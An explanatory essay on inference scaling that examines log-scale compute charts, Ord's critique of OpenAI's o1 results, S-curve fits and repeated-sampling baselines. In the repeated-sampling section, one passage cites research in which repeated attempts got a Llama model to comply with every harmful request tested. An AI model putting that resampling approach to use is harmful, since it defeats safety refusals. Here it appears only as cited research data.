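# Skeptical readings of the log-scale charts behind inference scaling

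## What a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis means

Inference scaling means getting better answers from a trained AI model by using more computation each time it answers, through longer reasoning or more attempts at the same problem. Researchers also call it test-time scaling. It became widely known in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its o1 model with a chart showing accuracy on a mathematics exam rising in a more or less straight line with the compute used to answer. Many people read the chart as evidence of a new way to improve AI at a time when training ever larger models seemed to be running into trouble. Critics, most prominently the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, replied that the horizontal axis was logarithmic, so the steady gains in accuracy required exponentially more compute. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) also expects the shift from training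 compute to inference compute to affect AI governance, with the effects depending on whether companies use the new compute to serve customers or to train further models in the lab.

### Tokens, training and inference

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. The model does a similar amount of calculation for each token it writes, and AI companies charge by the token. For a given model, tokens, compute and dollars are therefore largely interchangeable on the horizontal axis of a chart.

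The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build such a model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines it. One post-training method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In the dispute over inference scaling, "RL training" nearly always means training on tasks whose results a computer can check automatically, such as those in mathematics and programming.

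RL training produced reasoning models, and o1 was OpenAI's first. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. OpenAI leaves these reasoning tokens out of the visible answer but bills them as output, so a two-line reply can cost as much as a long essay. Inference means running the trained model, and inference compute is the computation used to produce each answer.

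The claim that inference compute forms a new axis along which AI improves appears in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, which reported that performance rose steadily both with more RL training and with more time spent thinking. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, describes the RL training as training the model in better reasoning techniques and the added thinking time as letting it think for longer. A company pays for training once but pays for inference every time the model is used.

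Researchers studied inference-scaling methods before o1 made them famous, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A month before OpenAI's announcement, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) compared a small model, given extra compute at answer time, with a pre-trained model about 14 times larger. It found that the extra compute helped more than the larger size in some cases, especially on easy questions. Inference scaling is attractive partly because pre-training may run short of data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, gives the limited supply of human data as a reason why inference compute matters more.

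Later work supports the basic observation. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared several ways of using inference compute. No single method was best everywhere, but for a given type of model the best achievable performance kept rising with the compute budget. More inference compute therefore does improve accuracy, and the shape of the curve determines how much compute a given improvement takes.

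### The log-x chart

Each step along a logarithmic axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000), whereas each step along an ordinary axis adds a fixed amount. A tenfold step is called a decade.

Most people who have seen a logarithmic axis saw it on a chart of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The vertical axis of that chart is logarithmic and might run from a thousand transistors to 50 billion, while the horizontal axis shows years on a linear scale. A straight line on the chart means that the number of transistors grows exponentially, which is faster than the line makes it look.

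The o1 chart instead has its logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis, so equal steps to the right multiply the input, while equal steps upward only add to the output. Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, proposes the name "log-x chart" because few people remember which of the technical terms, "linear-log" and "log-linear", is which. The progress is less dramatic than it looks, and Ord calls it "a disappointing logarithmic increase in capabilities". He adds that such charts are rare in science and technology and appear when the output barely responds to the input.

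Others view this kind of scaling favourably. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stated in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics questions improves logarithmically with the number of thinking tokens, and gave this as an example of predictable improvement. Ord acknowledges in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the industry generally regards a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis as good scaling behaviour.

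Nobody has a general theory of why the line should be straight, although for repeated attempts, variation in difficulty across problems explains much of the pattern. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) finds no universal scaling law for answer-time compute, partly because the methods work so differently and partly because results depend on problem difficulty and feedback accuracy. The straight line is an observed pattern, known to hold only where people have measured it.

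### What the line costs

Write A for accuracy in percent and C for cost per task in dollars, meaning the money spent on inference for one problem whether or not the model solves it. A straight line on a log-x chart is then

A = a + b·log10(C)

where a is the accuracy at a cost of one dollar and b is the number of points gained per decade. Solving for C gives

C = 10^((A − a)/b)

so cost is exponential in accuracy. Differentiating the first equation gives the marginal gain, the accuracy that a little extra money buys:

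dA/dC = b/(C·ln 10)

With C in the denominator, someone who already spends ten times as much gets a tenth as much from the next cent.

Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 20% to 80% as the cost per task goes from $0.10 to $10. It gains 60 points over two tenfold increases in cost, or 30 points per decade, so b = 30, and a = 50 because the line passes through 50% at $1. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. At that rate, ignoring the cost of input tokens, ten cents buys 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, the length of a short essay. Ten dollars buys 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, the length of a long novel.

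| Accuracy | Cost per task | Extra cost of the last ten points | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.10 | | $0.50 |
| 30% | $0.22 | $0.12 | $0.72 |
| 40% | $0.46 | $0.25 | $1.16 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $0.54 | $2.00 |
| 60% | $2.15 | $1.15 | $3.59 |
| 70% | $4.64 | $2.49 | $6.63 |
| 80% | $10.00 | $5.36 | $12.50 |

Each ten-point gain multiplies the cost per task by 10^(10/30), or 2.15, so the same gain adds more dollars at higher scores. Going from 20% to 30% adds less than 12 cents per task, while going from 70% to 80% adds $5.36, about 46 times as much. The cost per correct answer, which is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks solved, rises from $0.50 at 20% to $12.50 at 80%.

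The average of $12.50 per correct answer at 80% accuracy understates the cost of the last gains, because most of those answers were available for less. Over 100 tasks, going from 70% to 80% accuracy raises the bill from $464 to $1,000 and yields ten more correct answers, at about $54 each.

Whether that is a bad deal depends on what a correct answer is worth. Suppose a correct answer is worth V dollars and a wrong one loses only the money spent on it. Under the marginal-gain formula, the best budget per task is then b/(100·ln 10) of V, or about 13% in the example. The right budget is 13 cents for an answer worth $1 and the full $10 for one worth $77. A mathematician stuck on a lemma and a company answering support tickets could therefore rightly draw opposite conclusions from the same line.

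### Why the line has to bend

If the example's line is extended in both directions, it reaches 0% accuracy at about 2 cents per task and 100% at about $46, and at $100 it gives 110%. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the straight stretch has to be the middle of an S-curve. The curve is flat at the bottom, where the budget is too small for nearly every problem, and at the top, where the remaining problems are very hard or beyond the model at any price. In his Forethought essay, Ord finds that the published curves for repeated attempts are quite linear between about 20% and 80%, where most of the gains happen.

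Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use a convenient formula for such a curve. They fitted it to RL training compute, which is a different quantity, but the shape serves here as well. With the letters changed to suit the example, it reads

A = A0 + (P − A0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^s)

where A0 is the starting score, P the plateau, Cmid the cost at which half of the total gain has arrived, and s the steepness. Set A0 to 0, P to 100, Cmid to $1 and s to 0.6. The curve then passes through 20% at $0.10, 50% at $1 and 80% at $10, just as the line does, and in between it never strays as much as two points from the line. Past $10 they part company. At $100 the S-curve stands at 94%, so that tenfold increase in spending has bought 14 points instead of 30, and the next one buys about 4.

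Data from the straight stretch therefore reveal little about where the plateau lies. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the customary form for pre-training, to part of a training run of 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Using the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%. An S-curve fitted to the same data predicted 64.5%.

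That result supports the S-curve, but it comes from one well-behaved training recipe. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both the S-curve and the straight line as local approximations within a single model of RL training, and reports that the reliability of the fitted curves varied with the training data and the test. A clean straight line is weak evidence about what happens beyond the largest amount of compute tested.

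### How one curve can beat another

Changing Cmid, s or P gives three different kinds of improvement, and they are worth very different amounts.

Lowering Cmid shifts the whole curve to the left, dividing the cost of every score by the same factor. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* reported a gain of this sort. Its better way of allocating compute beat drawing N answers and keeping the best-rated one, while using a quarter of the compute. In the example, a fourfold saving lowers the cost of 80% accuracy from $10 to $2.50. A user who kept spending the same amount would gain 30·log10(4), or 18 points, anywhere on the straight stretch. This is useful, but the next ten points still multiply the cost by 2.15, and Ord remarks in the Forethought essay that dividing an exponential cost by a constant does not usually count as great progress. Such savings would add up to more if they recurred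 every year.

A steeper slope lowers the multiplier on cost for each gain in score. Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, a technique from game-playing programs. The basic algorithm, minimax, chooses a move by examining every sequence of moves down to some depth, so the number of positions grows exponentially with depth. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 30^4, or 810,000, positions. Alpha-beta pruning skips the branches that cannot affect the choice. At best it halves the exponent, so the same search takes on the order of 30^2 positions, or roughly a thousand. The growth is still exponential, but the program can look about twice as far ahead with the same compute, which would double the slope on a log-x chart. If the slope doubles from 30 to 60 points per decade, ten more points multiply the cost by only 1.47, and a model that starts at 20% for $0.10 reaches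 80% for $1 instead of $10. Slopes should be compared at similar scores, because every S-curve is steepest near its middle, and a model scoring around 50% will look steeper than one scoring around 85% even if the method has not improved.

If one method plateaus at 40% and another at 80%, only the second can reach 60%, no matter how much compute the first gets. The second may still look worse at first. Khatri and colleagues show that one training run can improve quickly and plateau low while a slower run overtakes it later, and they advise developers to raise the plateau first and work on efficiency afterwards.

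A chart with one point per model can't show any of these improvements. Suppose an old model scores 50% at $1 per task and its successor scores 80% at $10. If the old model follows the line in the example, it would also have scored 80% at $10, and the successor may be no better. Finding out requires running both models at the same cost.

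## OpenAI's o1 chart of September 2024

The figure in OpenAI's announcement of o1 has two scatter plots. The left one plots accuracy against the compute used for RL training, and the right one plots it against "test-time compute", another name for inference compute. The right-hand plot set off the argument over inference scaling. OpenAI wrote in the caption that o1's performance "smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute", and in the text that it "consistently improves" with more time spent thinking.

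### The test-time panel

The chart shows accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for very strong high school students. Each exam has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare. The vertical axis gives pass@1, the share of problems solved with one answer per problem. The horizontal axis is marked "log scale" but has no numbers.

Readers can still tell how wide the panel is without labels, because the tick marks on a logarithmic axis crowd together before each power of ten. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord finds that the axis spans almost exactly two factors of ten, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* also puts the width at roughly a hundredfold. Ord reads accuracy as rising from roughly 20% to roughly 80% over that range.

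With a hundred times the compute, o1 went from solving about 3 of the exam's 15 problems to about 12. The slope is 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, the same as in the previous section's worked example. Each doubling of compute adds about 9 points, or a little more than one problem.

OpenAI ran o1 at its maximal compute setting unless it stated otherwise, so the 74% it announced for single answers presumably belongs at the high-compute end of the axis. Its earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12% on the same contest. At the low-compute end of the panel, o1 solved only about one more problem than GPT-4o, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the two models used similar amounts of compute at that point.

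### Steady gains at multiplying cost

*Test time compute scaling for OpenAI o1 is a huge deal*, posted minutes after the announcement, called the upper bound on performance "unbounded". Ord's first complaint is about such readings. The dots on the chart rise at an even pace, but the compute behind them increases by a factor of about 2.15 for every ten points. Other readers noticed this independently, including ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, which pointed it out in its write-up of o1 and asked how far the pattern would go.

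In his log-x essay for Forethought, Ord adds that computer scientists often treat exponential growth in the resources a problem requires as a sign that it is intractable, and that such growth is typical of brute force, which means trying the most basic approach over and over. The analogy is loose, because problems in computer science can keep getting larger, as when someone who can plan a route through 20 cities wants one through 200, while an exam score stops at 100%. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much compute, and whether that is affordable depends on how much it cost to reach 20%.

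The objection also doesn't refute OpenAI's main observation that the score kept rising with more test-time compute. The dots span a hundredfold range of compute and show no obvious plateau. A user stuck at 50% who could pay for ten times the compute could get a higher score.

### Missing numbers and missing baselines

The panel doesn't show the price at the bottom, so a reader can compute cost ratios from it but not actual costs. The leftmost dot could have cost one cent per problem and the rightmost a dollar, or the leftmost a dollar and the rightmost $100.

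The announcement gives no reason for leaving numbers off the axis. It lists competitive advantage among OpenAI's reasons for hiding o1's raw chains of thought, and the same motive would explain the missing numbers. Outsiders could recover part of the information by running the released model. ARC Prize reported that o1 took 70 hours on 400 public puzzles that took GPT-4o 30 minutes, or 140 times as long. But this measures one setting on a different test, so it doesn't supply the numbers for OpenAI's axis.

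Ord also wanted two more curves on the chart. One would show brute force, where the same kind of model answers many times and the best answer is kept. Published curves for repeated attempts look much like o1's between 20% and 80%, so readers can't tell from the shape alone whether a model reasons better or just gets more tries. Ord guesses that o1 does beat brute force, since it took so long to develop, but he finds little evidence for this in OpenAI's data. The vertical axis does provide some, because it shows pass@1, which counts one submitted answer per problem. Whatever o1 did with its extra compute, it had to choose that answer without checking it against the correct one, whereas repeated-attempt curves often credit a model if any of its many answers is right.

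The other missing curve would show how people's scores rise as they get more time. Ord points to a chart of machine-learning research tasks on which the human curve climbs more steeply than those of the models. METR (2026), the research organisation whose staff produced that chart, still draws its typical agent curve as flattening earlier than the human one, and considers this accurate for most tasks today. It is unclear whether this holds for AIME problems, which a good contestant solves in minutes or not at all. In a later post, Ord asks more generally whether an AI gains as much from ten times the tokens as a person does from ten times the time.

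OpenAI could have drawn either curve. Without them, the panel shows that o1 improves with compute, but not that it improves unusually well. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* provides a rough substitute, estimating that the advantage of reasoning models on certain benchmarks, including a mock AIME, is equivalent to ten times the training compute. That comparison covers RL training and longer thinking together, so it can't show how much the longer thinking alone contributed.

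The panel also covers only one contest, in a subject where answers are short and easy to check. OpenAI's own announcement gives reason not to generalise from it, since human judges preferred o1-preview, the early release, to GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics and coding, but not on some natural-language tasks. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) tested reasoning models on problems such as calendar planning and navigation, and found that the advantage of inference scaling varied by task and shrank as problems became more complex.

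Ord's later work supports OpenAI on this point. He reports that scores rise from 20% to 80% across quite a variety of models and benchmarks when inference compute increases a hundredfold, especially on tests that demand reasoning, although some plateau below 80% or improve more slowly. The o1 panel therefore seems representative of reasoning benchmarks but a poor guide to other kinds.

### The same complaint about pre-training

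OpenAI labelled the axis as logarithmic, and such axes are standard in scaling research. Anyone who objects to the o1 chart for using one seems bound to object also to the charts that led AI companies to build ever bigger models. Ord does object to those charts in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025).

His target is a 2020 OpenAI paper on pre-training, whose famous graphs show a model's test loss falling in a straight line as compute grows. Test loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Both axes of those graphs are logarithmic, and a straight line on such a chart is a power law:

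L = k·C^(−0.05)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and k is a constant. To halve L, one has to multiply C by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2^20, or about a million. Ord checks this against the graph itself, where the loss drops from 6 to 3 while compute rises from 10^−7 to 10^−1 in the paper's units. The exponents for the other inputs are less extreme but still harsh. By his reading, halving the loss takes 2^11, or about 2,000, times the data, and 2^13, or about 8,000, times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

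The models built on these laws followed the same pattern. GPT-3 used about 70 times the training compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times that of GPT-3. Each was noticeably better than the last, but Ord remarks that people would expect a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources in any other area of life.

So his complaint is about all compute scaling. He wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* in February 2026 that every kind of compute scaling is "quite inefficient on most standard metrics", and that the steady gains come from exponential growth in inputs, which can't continue forever. This position is consistent, but it weakens the criticism of o1. Pre-training had poor returns by the same standard and still produced GPT-4, so a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis can't be a sign that a method is about to disappoint. The important difference is that inference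 compute costs money at every use, which the shape of the line doesn't show.

The figure of a million also depends on which measure of loss is halved. Nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly, so the loss has a floor above zero. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) counts only the part of the loss above the floor. Using the later, widely used Chinchilla scaling law of 2022, it estimates that halving this part takes roughly 90 times the compute. The two figures come from different studies, so the change of measure can't account for the whole gap between 90 and a million. Ord treats the bend in the Chinchilla curve as evidence of scaling even worse than a power law, but a power law with a floor also bends that way.

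### Twenty to eighty percent on other scales

The same test can be applied to the o1 panel. Ord calls its gains disappointing because a hundredfold increase in compute only added 60 points. Suppose the vertical axis showed odds instead. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds = p/(1 − p)

At 20% accuracy the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. At 80% they are 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds have risen 16-fold for 100 times the compute, and since 100^0.6 is about 16,

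odds = k·C^0.6

This is a power law with an exponent of 0.6, slightly better than a square root. Returns still diminish, because ten times the compute only quadruples the odds, but few people would call them hopeless, since doubling the odds takes about 3.2 times the compute.

This formula describes the same o1 results. Solving it for accuracy gives the S-curve in the previous section, which hardly differed from the straight line over this range. OpenAI's data points therefore aren't enough to distinguish the two descriptions.

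| Vertical scale | Left end of panel | Right end of panel | Effect of 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 20% | 80% | adds 60 points |
| Share of answers wrong | 80% | 20% | divides it by 4 |
| Odds of a right answer | 1 to 4 | 4 to 1 | multiplies them by 16 |
| Chance of 20 right answers in a row | practically zero | about 1% | still almost always fails |

The choice of scale matters even more when comparing a rich user with a poor one. Fogelson and colleagues prove that if two developers' compute grows at different exponential rates, their scores eventually converge on any measure with a ceiling, while on a measure without one the richer developer can stay ahead permanently. If the o1 formula holds beyond the panel, a user who spends 100 times as much as another always has 16 times the odds. That lead is 60 percentage points when the poorer user scores 20%,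 about 18 at 80%, and a little over 1 at 98.5%.

With so many scales to choose from, one can always find a scale that makes the results look good. The defensible choice is the scale on which equal steps are equally valuable to the people using the answers, which depends on what they use the answers for.

Percentage points are the right measure for a company that sells separate answers of equal value and loses only the cost of inference on each wrong one. Ord's arithmetic holds in full for that company, and converting the score to odds doesn't reduce what it pays for inference.

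They are wrong for someone who needs many answers to be right together. Take a job of 20 steps, each as hard as an average AIME problem, in which one mistake spoils the result. At 80% accuracy per step, the job succeeds about 1% of the time. If the odds formula held for two more tenfold increases in compute, accuracy per step would rise to 94% and then 98.5%, and the job would succeed 30% and then 73% of the time. Nearly all the improvement in OpenAI's panel is therefore worthless for this job, which would benefit mainly from the smaller gains that come after it. METR similarly notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, and it suggests counting reductions in the error rate by factors of ten. It is a large assumption that the formula would hold that far, and a plateau at 90% per step would leave the job failing most of the time.

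Odds are a good scale for comparing methods at different scores, because the exponent doesn't shrink near 0% or 100% as a slope in percentage points does. The exponent describes the model's behaviour well but doesn't measure how much that behaviour is worth.

Another candidate is the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Fogelson and colleagues contrast two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be correct, so the score can't exceed 100%. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible, which has no upper limit. Returns to compute can look much better when measured by task length. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that, up to some length, AI systems use more compute on larger tasks much as people spend more hours on them, so the AI's cost stays a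 constant fraction of the human cost. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), supports this and reports that the compute needed for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. The proportionality is loose, since AISI's round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one would imply a steeper rise if taken literally. The o1 panel can't be redrawn on this scale because an AIME paper has no long tasks.

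Ord concedes much of this in *The Scaling Paradox*. He writes that financial returns may grow very quickly as the technical measures of quality improve, and that if they grow faster than the compute bill, companies face increasing returns and should invest as much as they can. He also thinks a system that could replace more than half of human labour might justify enormous costs. He offers no data for these possibilities, but they mean that his case against the chart is only about benchmark points. METR mentions a 2026 OpenAI chart that plots a model's probability of solving an open problem in geometry, the Erdős unit-distance problem, against test-time compute. A new theorem is more clearly valuable than a higher benchmark score, and might justify a hundredfold increase in compute costs.

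### Later charts with numbers on the axis

The best early answer to the numbers missing from OpenAI's chart came from an open model. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They shortened the model's thinking by cutting it off at a token limit and making it answer, and lengthened it by blocking the marker that ends the reasoning and adding the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop, but after the added "Wait" it checks again and finds three.

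Muennighoff and colleagues' chart for the 2024 AIME has a logarithmic axis labeled 512, 2,048 and 8,192 thinking tokens. At the right-hand end, the model solves 57% of the problems with an average of 7,320 tokens, or about 5,500 words of reasoning, per problem. Dividing the tokens by the success rate gives about 13,000 thinking tokens per correct answer. Nobody can do this calculation for o1 from OpenAI's panel. Muennighoff and colleagues present their curves as the first reproduction of OpenAI's, but they can only have reproduced the shape, because OpenAI published no quantities to match.

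Without the added "Wait", the model scored 50%. Adding it raised the score by 7 points before the curve flattened and the model began to fall into repetitive loops. The test has 30 problems, so 7 points is two problems. The researchers also compared two versions of their training data and found a gap half that size, with a 95% interval from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The left-hand part of the curve may look too steep, because a model interrupted mid-thought may do worse than one that planned to be brief. METR recommends telling an agent its budget in advance for this reason, but Muennighoff and colleagues tried that and found that their model couldn't reliably count its tokens.

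By 2026, government evaluators were publishing such charts at much larger token budgets. AISI plots success rates against total tokens on a numbered logarithmic axis, and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. If those are percentage points, the slope is close to that of the o1 panel, but the token counts are much higher. Ten million tokens is more than a thousand times what s1 used on an exam problem, yet without numbers the two charts could look alike.

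McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, want evaluators to report capability as a function of inference compute instead of as a single score at a fixed budget. OpenAI's panel did that in 2024, when most announcements gave one number per test. McFadyen and colleagues also ask evaluators to control for the range of compute when comparing generations of models, which is impossible with OpenAI's panel because its compute axis has no numbers.

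## Repeated sampling as a brute-force baseline

The brute-force curve that Ord wanted to see on OpenAI's chart exists for other models. In *Large Language Monkeys*, published two months before o1 appeared, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models each problem up to 10,000 times and counted how many they solved at least once.

### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so the same prompt produces different answers on different runs. Brown and colleagues drew many independent answers to each problem, without showing the model its earlier attempts or any feedback on them. They measured coverage, also called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

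"Large Language Monkeys" tests repeated sampling on five benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics word problems, MiniF2F-MATH asks for proofs in the formal language Lean, CodeContests consists of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite asks a model to fix real GitHub issues. A proof checker or tests can grade answers to the last three automatically. For the word problems, the researchers compared each final answer with the known solution. Most runs used Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a session of browsing and editing code, they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and stopped at 250 attempts per issue.

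On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. The gain was larger for the much smaller Pythia-160M, which solved 0.27% of the MATH problems in one attempt and 57% in 10,000. Repetition didn't help the Pythia models on CodeContests, where none of the eight solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

Repeated sampling can also be good value at first, but later solutions cost far more. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for a total of $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. At the same price per attempt, 250 DeepSeek attempts on each of the 300 issues would cost $540. That works out to about 12 cents for each issue solved within the first five attempts and about $6.70 for each of the roughly 79 solved later.

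### Why repetition draws a straight line

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a single problem this curve is steep. With p = 0.05, coverage is 5% after one attempt, 40% after 10 and 99% after 100. But a benchmark contains problems of very different difficulty. Suppose it has four equally common types, each ten times harder than the one before:

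| Attempts | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.0005 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 85% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds between 22 and 25 percentage points of coverage, which looks like a straight line on a log-x chart. The model learns nothing between attempts. The line is straight because, with each tenfold increase, the model solves nearly all problems of one type and begins to solve the next hardest type. The slope is roughly the share of problems in each tenfold band of difficulty, here a quarter. At 10,000 attempts, no harder type remains, and coverage levels off just below 100%.

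The slope therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard problems as much as on the model. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but actual coverage is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Brown and colleagues also noticed that, on a given task, models of the same family had curves of similar shape and slope, shifted left or right, so the better model needed fewer attempts by a roughly constant factor. This is the least valuable of the three kinds of improvement that Ord distinguishes, and the only one that better models in these families brought to repeated sampling.

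For most tasks and models, Brown and colleagues could fit coverage with a formula in which its negative logarithm is a power law:

−log(coverage) ≈ a·k^(−b)

When coverage is high, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found the power law puzzling, because the chance of leaving any one problem unsolved falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law. They attribute the power law to a few very hard problems, which dominate the average once the model has solved the rest. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the power law appears for large k if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1).

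That condition means that each tenfold step towards harder problems contains 10^b times fewer problems than the one before. If b is 0.3, each step contains half as many problems as the last, and making ten times as many attempts halves the unsolved share. As b approaches zero, the steps approach equal numbers of problems, as in the example with four types, and coverage approaches a straight line on a log-x chart.

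Schaeffer and colleagues checked the distribution of difficulty directly, using Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models on MATH and a separate dataset of repeated attempts to make AI models comply with harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the second dataset. Attacks on it succeeded for every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of nearly impossible cases, and the success rate rose faster than any power law. The formula's good fit would be weaker evidence by itself, because Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, motivates the shape of the coverage curve from a different starting point, a statistical model of memorisation. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to estimate the spread of difficulty from a limited number of attempts and use it to forecast coverage at much larger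 numbers.

### Is o1 better than brute force?

In his Forethought essay, Ord uses these curves to argue that o1's line looks much like brute force. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves 27% of the MATH problems with one attempt and 83% with 100. That is a gain of 56 points for 100 times the compute, close to the 60 or so that o1 gained on the AIME. But any method will produce a roughly straight line if the compute it needs varies widely and evenly from problem to problem. This may explain why so many methods produce similar charts, and it means that the line is not evidence that o1 uses brute force.

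The main objection to the comparison is that o1's panel shows pass@1, whereas Llama's 83% is coverage, which assumes a verifier that always picks out a correct answer if there is one. Brown and colleagues also tried selecting one answer per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts, using majority voting, which picks the most common answer, and a reward model, which is trained to score answers. Most of the gains disappeared. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the largest improvement from any of their selection methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. When the right answer to a problem is rare, more attempts don't help majority voting, because a wrong answer is still more common.

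Guessing also raises coverage. On the AIME, a program that printed every number from 000 to 999 would reach 100% coverage in 1,000 attempts without reading the questions. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024), in *Keep Guessing?*, took the 128 MATH problems that Brown and colleagues used, ignored the questions, and guessed the most frequent answers in the benchmark's training set. A thousand guesses covered 73% of the problems. A thousand samples from Llama-3-70B covered 97%, but ten samples followed by 990 guesses covered 91%.

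All the Pythia models did worse than guessing. Yona and colleagues inspected ten correct answers from Pythia-12B, the best of them, and found wrong reasoning in nine. Pythia-160M's 57% is therefore poor evidence of hidden mathematical ability. Correct answers from stronger models are better evidence. Brown and colleagues graded 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems and found valid reasoning in over 90%. Guessing of this kind also doesn't help a model write a Lean proof or repair a code base, so it doesn't explain the results on those benchmarks.

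OpenAI's announcement of o1 offers a fairer baseline because it reports scores for methods that choose among many answers without using the answer key. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with a single answer, 83% with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93% with a learned scoring function selecting from 1,000. The announcement also includes voting results for GPT-4o and o1-preview.

These scores start from different levels, so the table compares them by their average exponent on the odds scale, which was 0.6 for o1's panel. Each extra answer counts as the same amount of compute.

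| Model and method | Test | Score | Compute multiplied by | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, more compute for one answer | AIME | about 20% to 80% | 100 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, perfect verifier | MATH | 27% to 83% | 100 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, benchmark's own tests | SWE-bench Lite | 16% to 56% | 250 | 0.35 |
| o1, learned scoring function | AIME | 74% to 93% | 1,000 | 0.22 |
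| o1, majority vote | AIME | 74% to 83% | 64 | 0.13 |
| o1-preview, majority vote | AIME | 45% to 57% | 64 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o, majority vote | AIME | 9% to 13% | 64 | 0.10 |

Only brute force with a perfect verifier comes close to the gains in o1's panel. The o1-preview result is the most informative because it starts at 45%, where a log-x curve should be steepest. Voting among 64 answers added 12 points to that score, while the line in o1's panel rises about 54 points for the same increase in compute. OpenAI's data are therefore better evidence than Ord allowed that o1 did more with its compute than answer repeatedly and take a vote.

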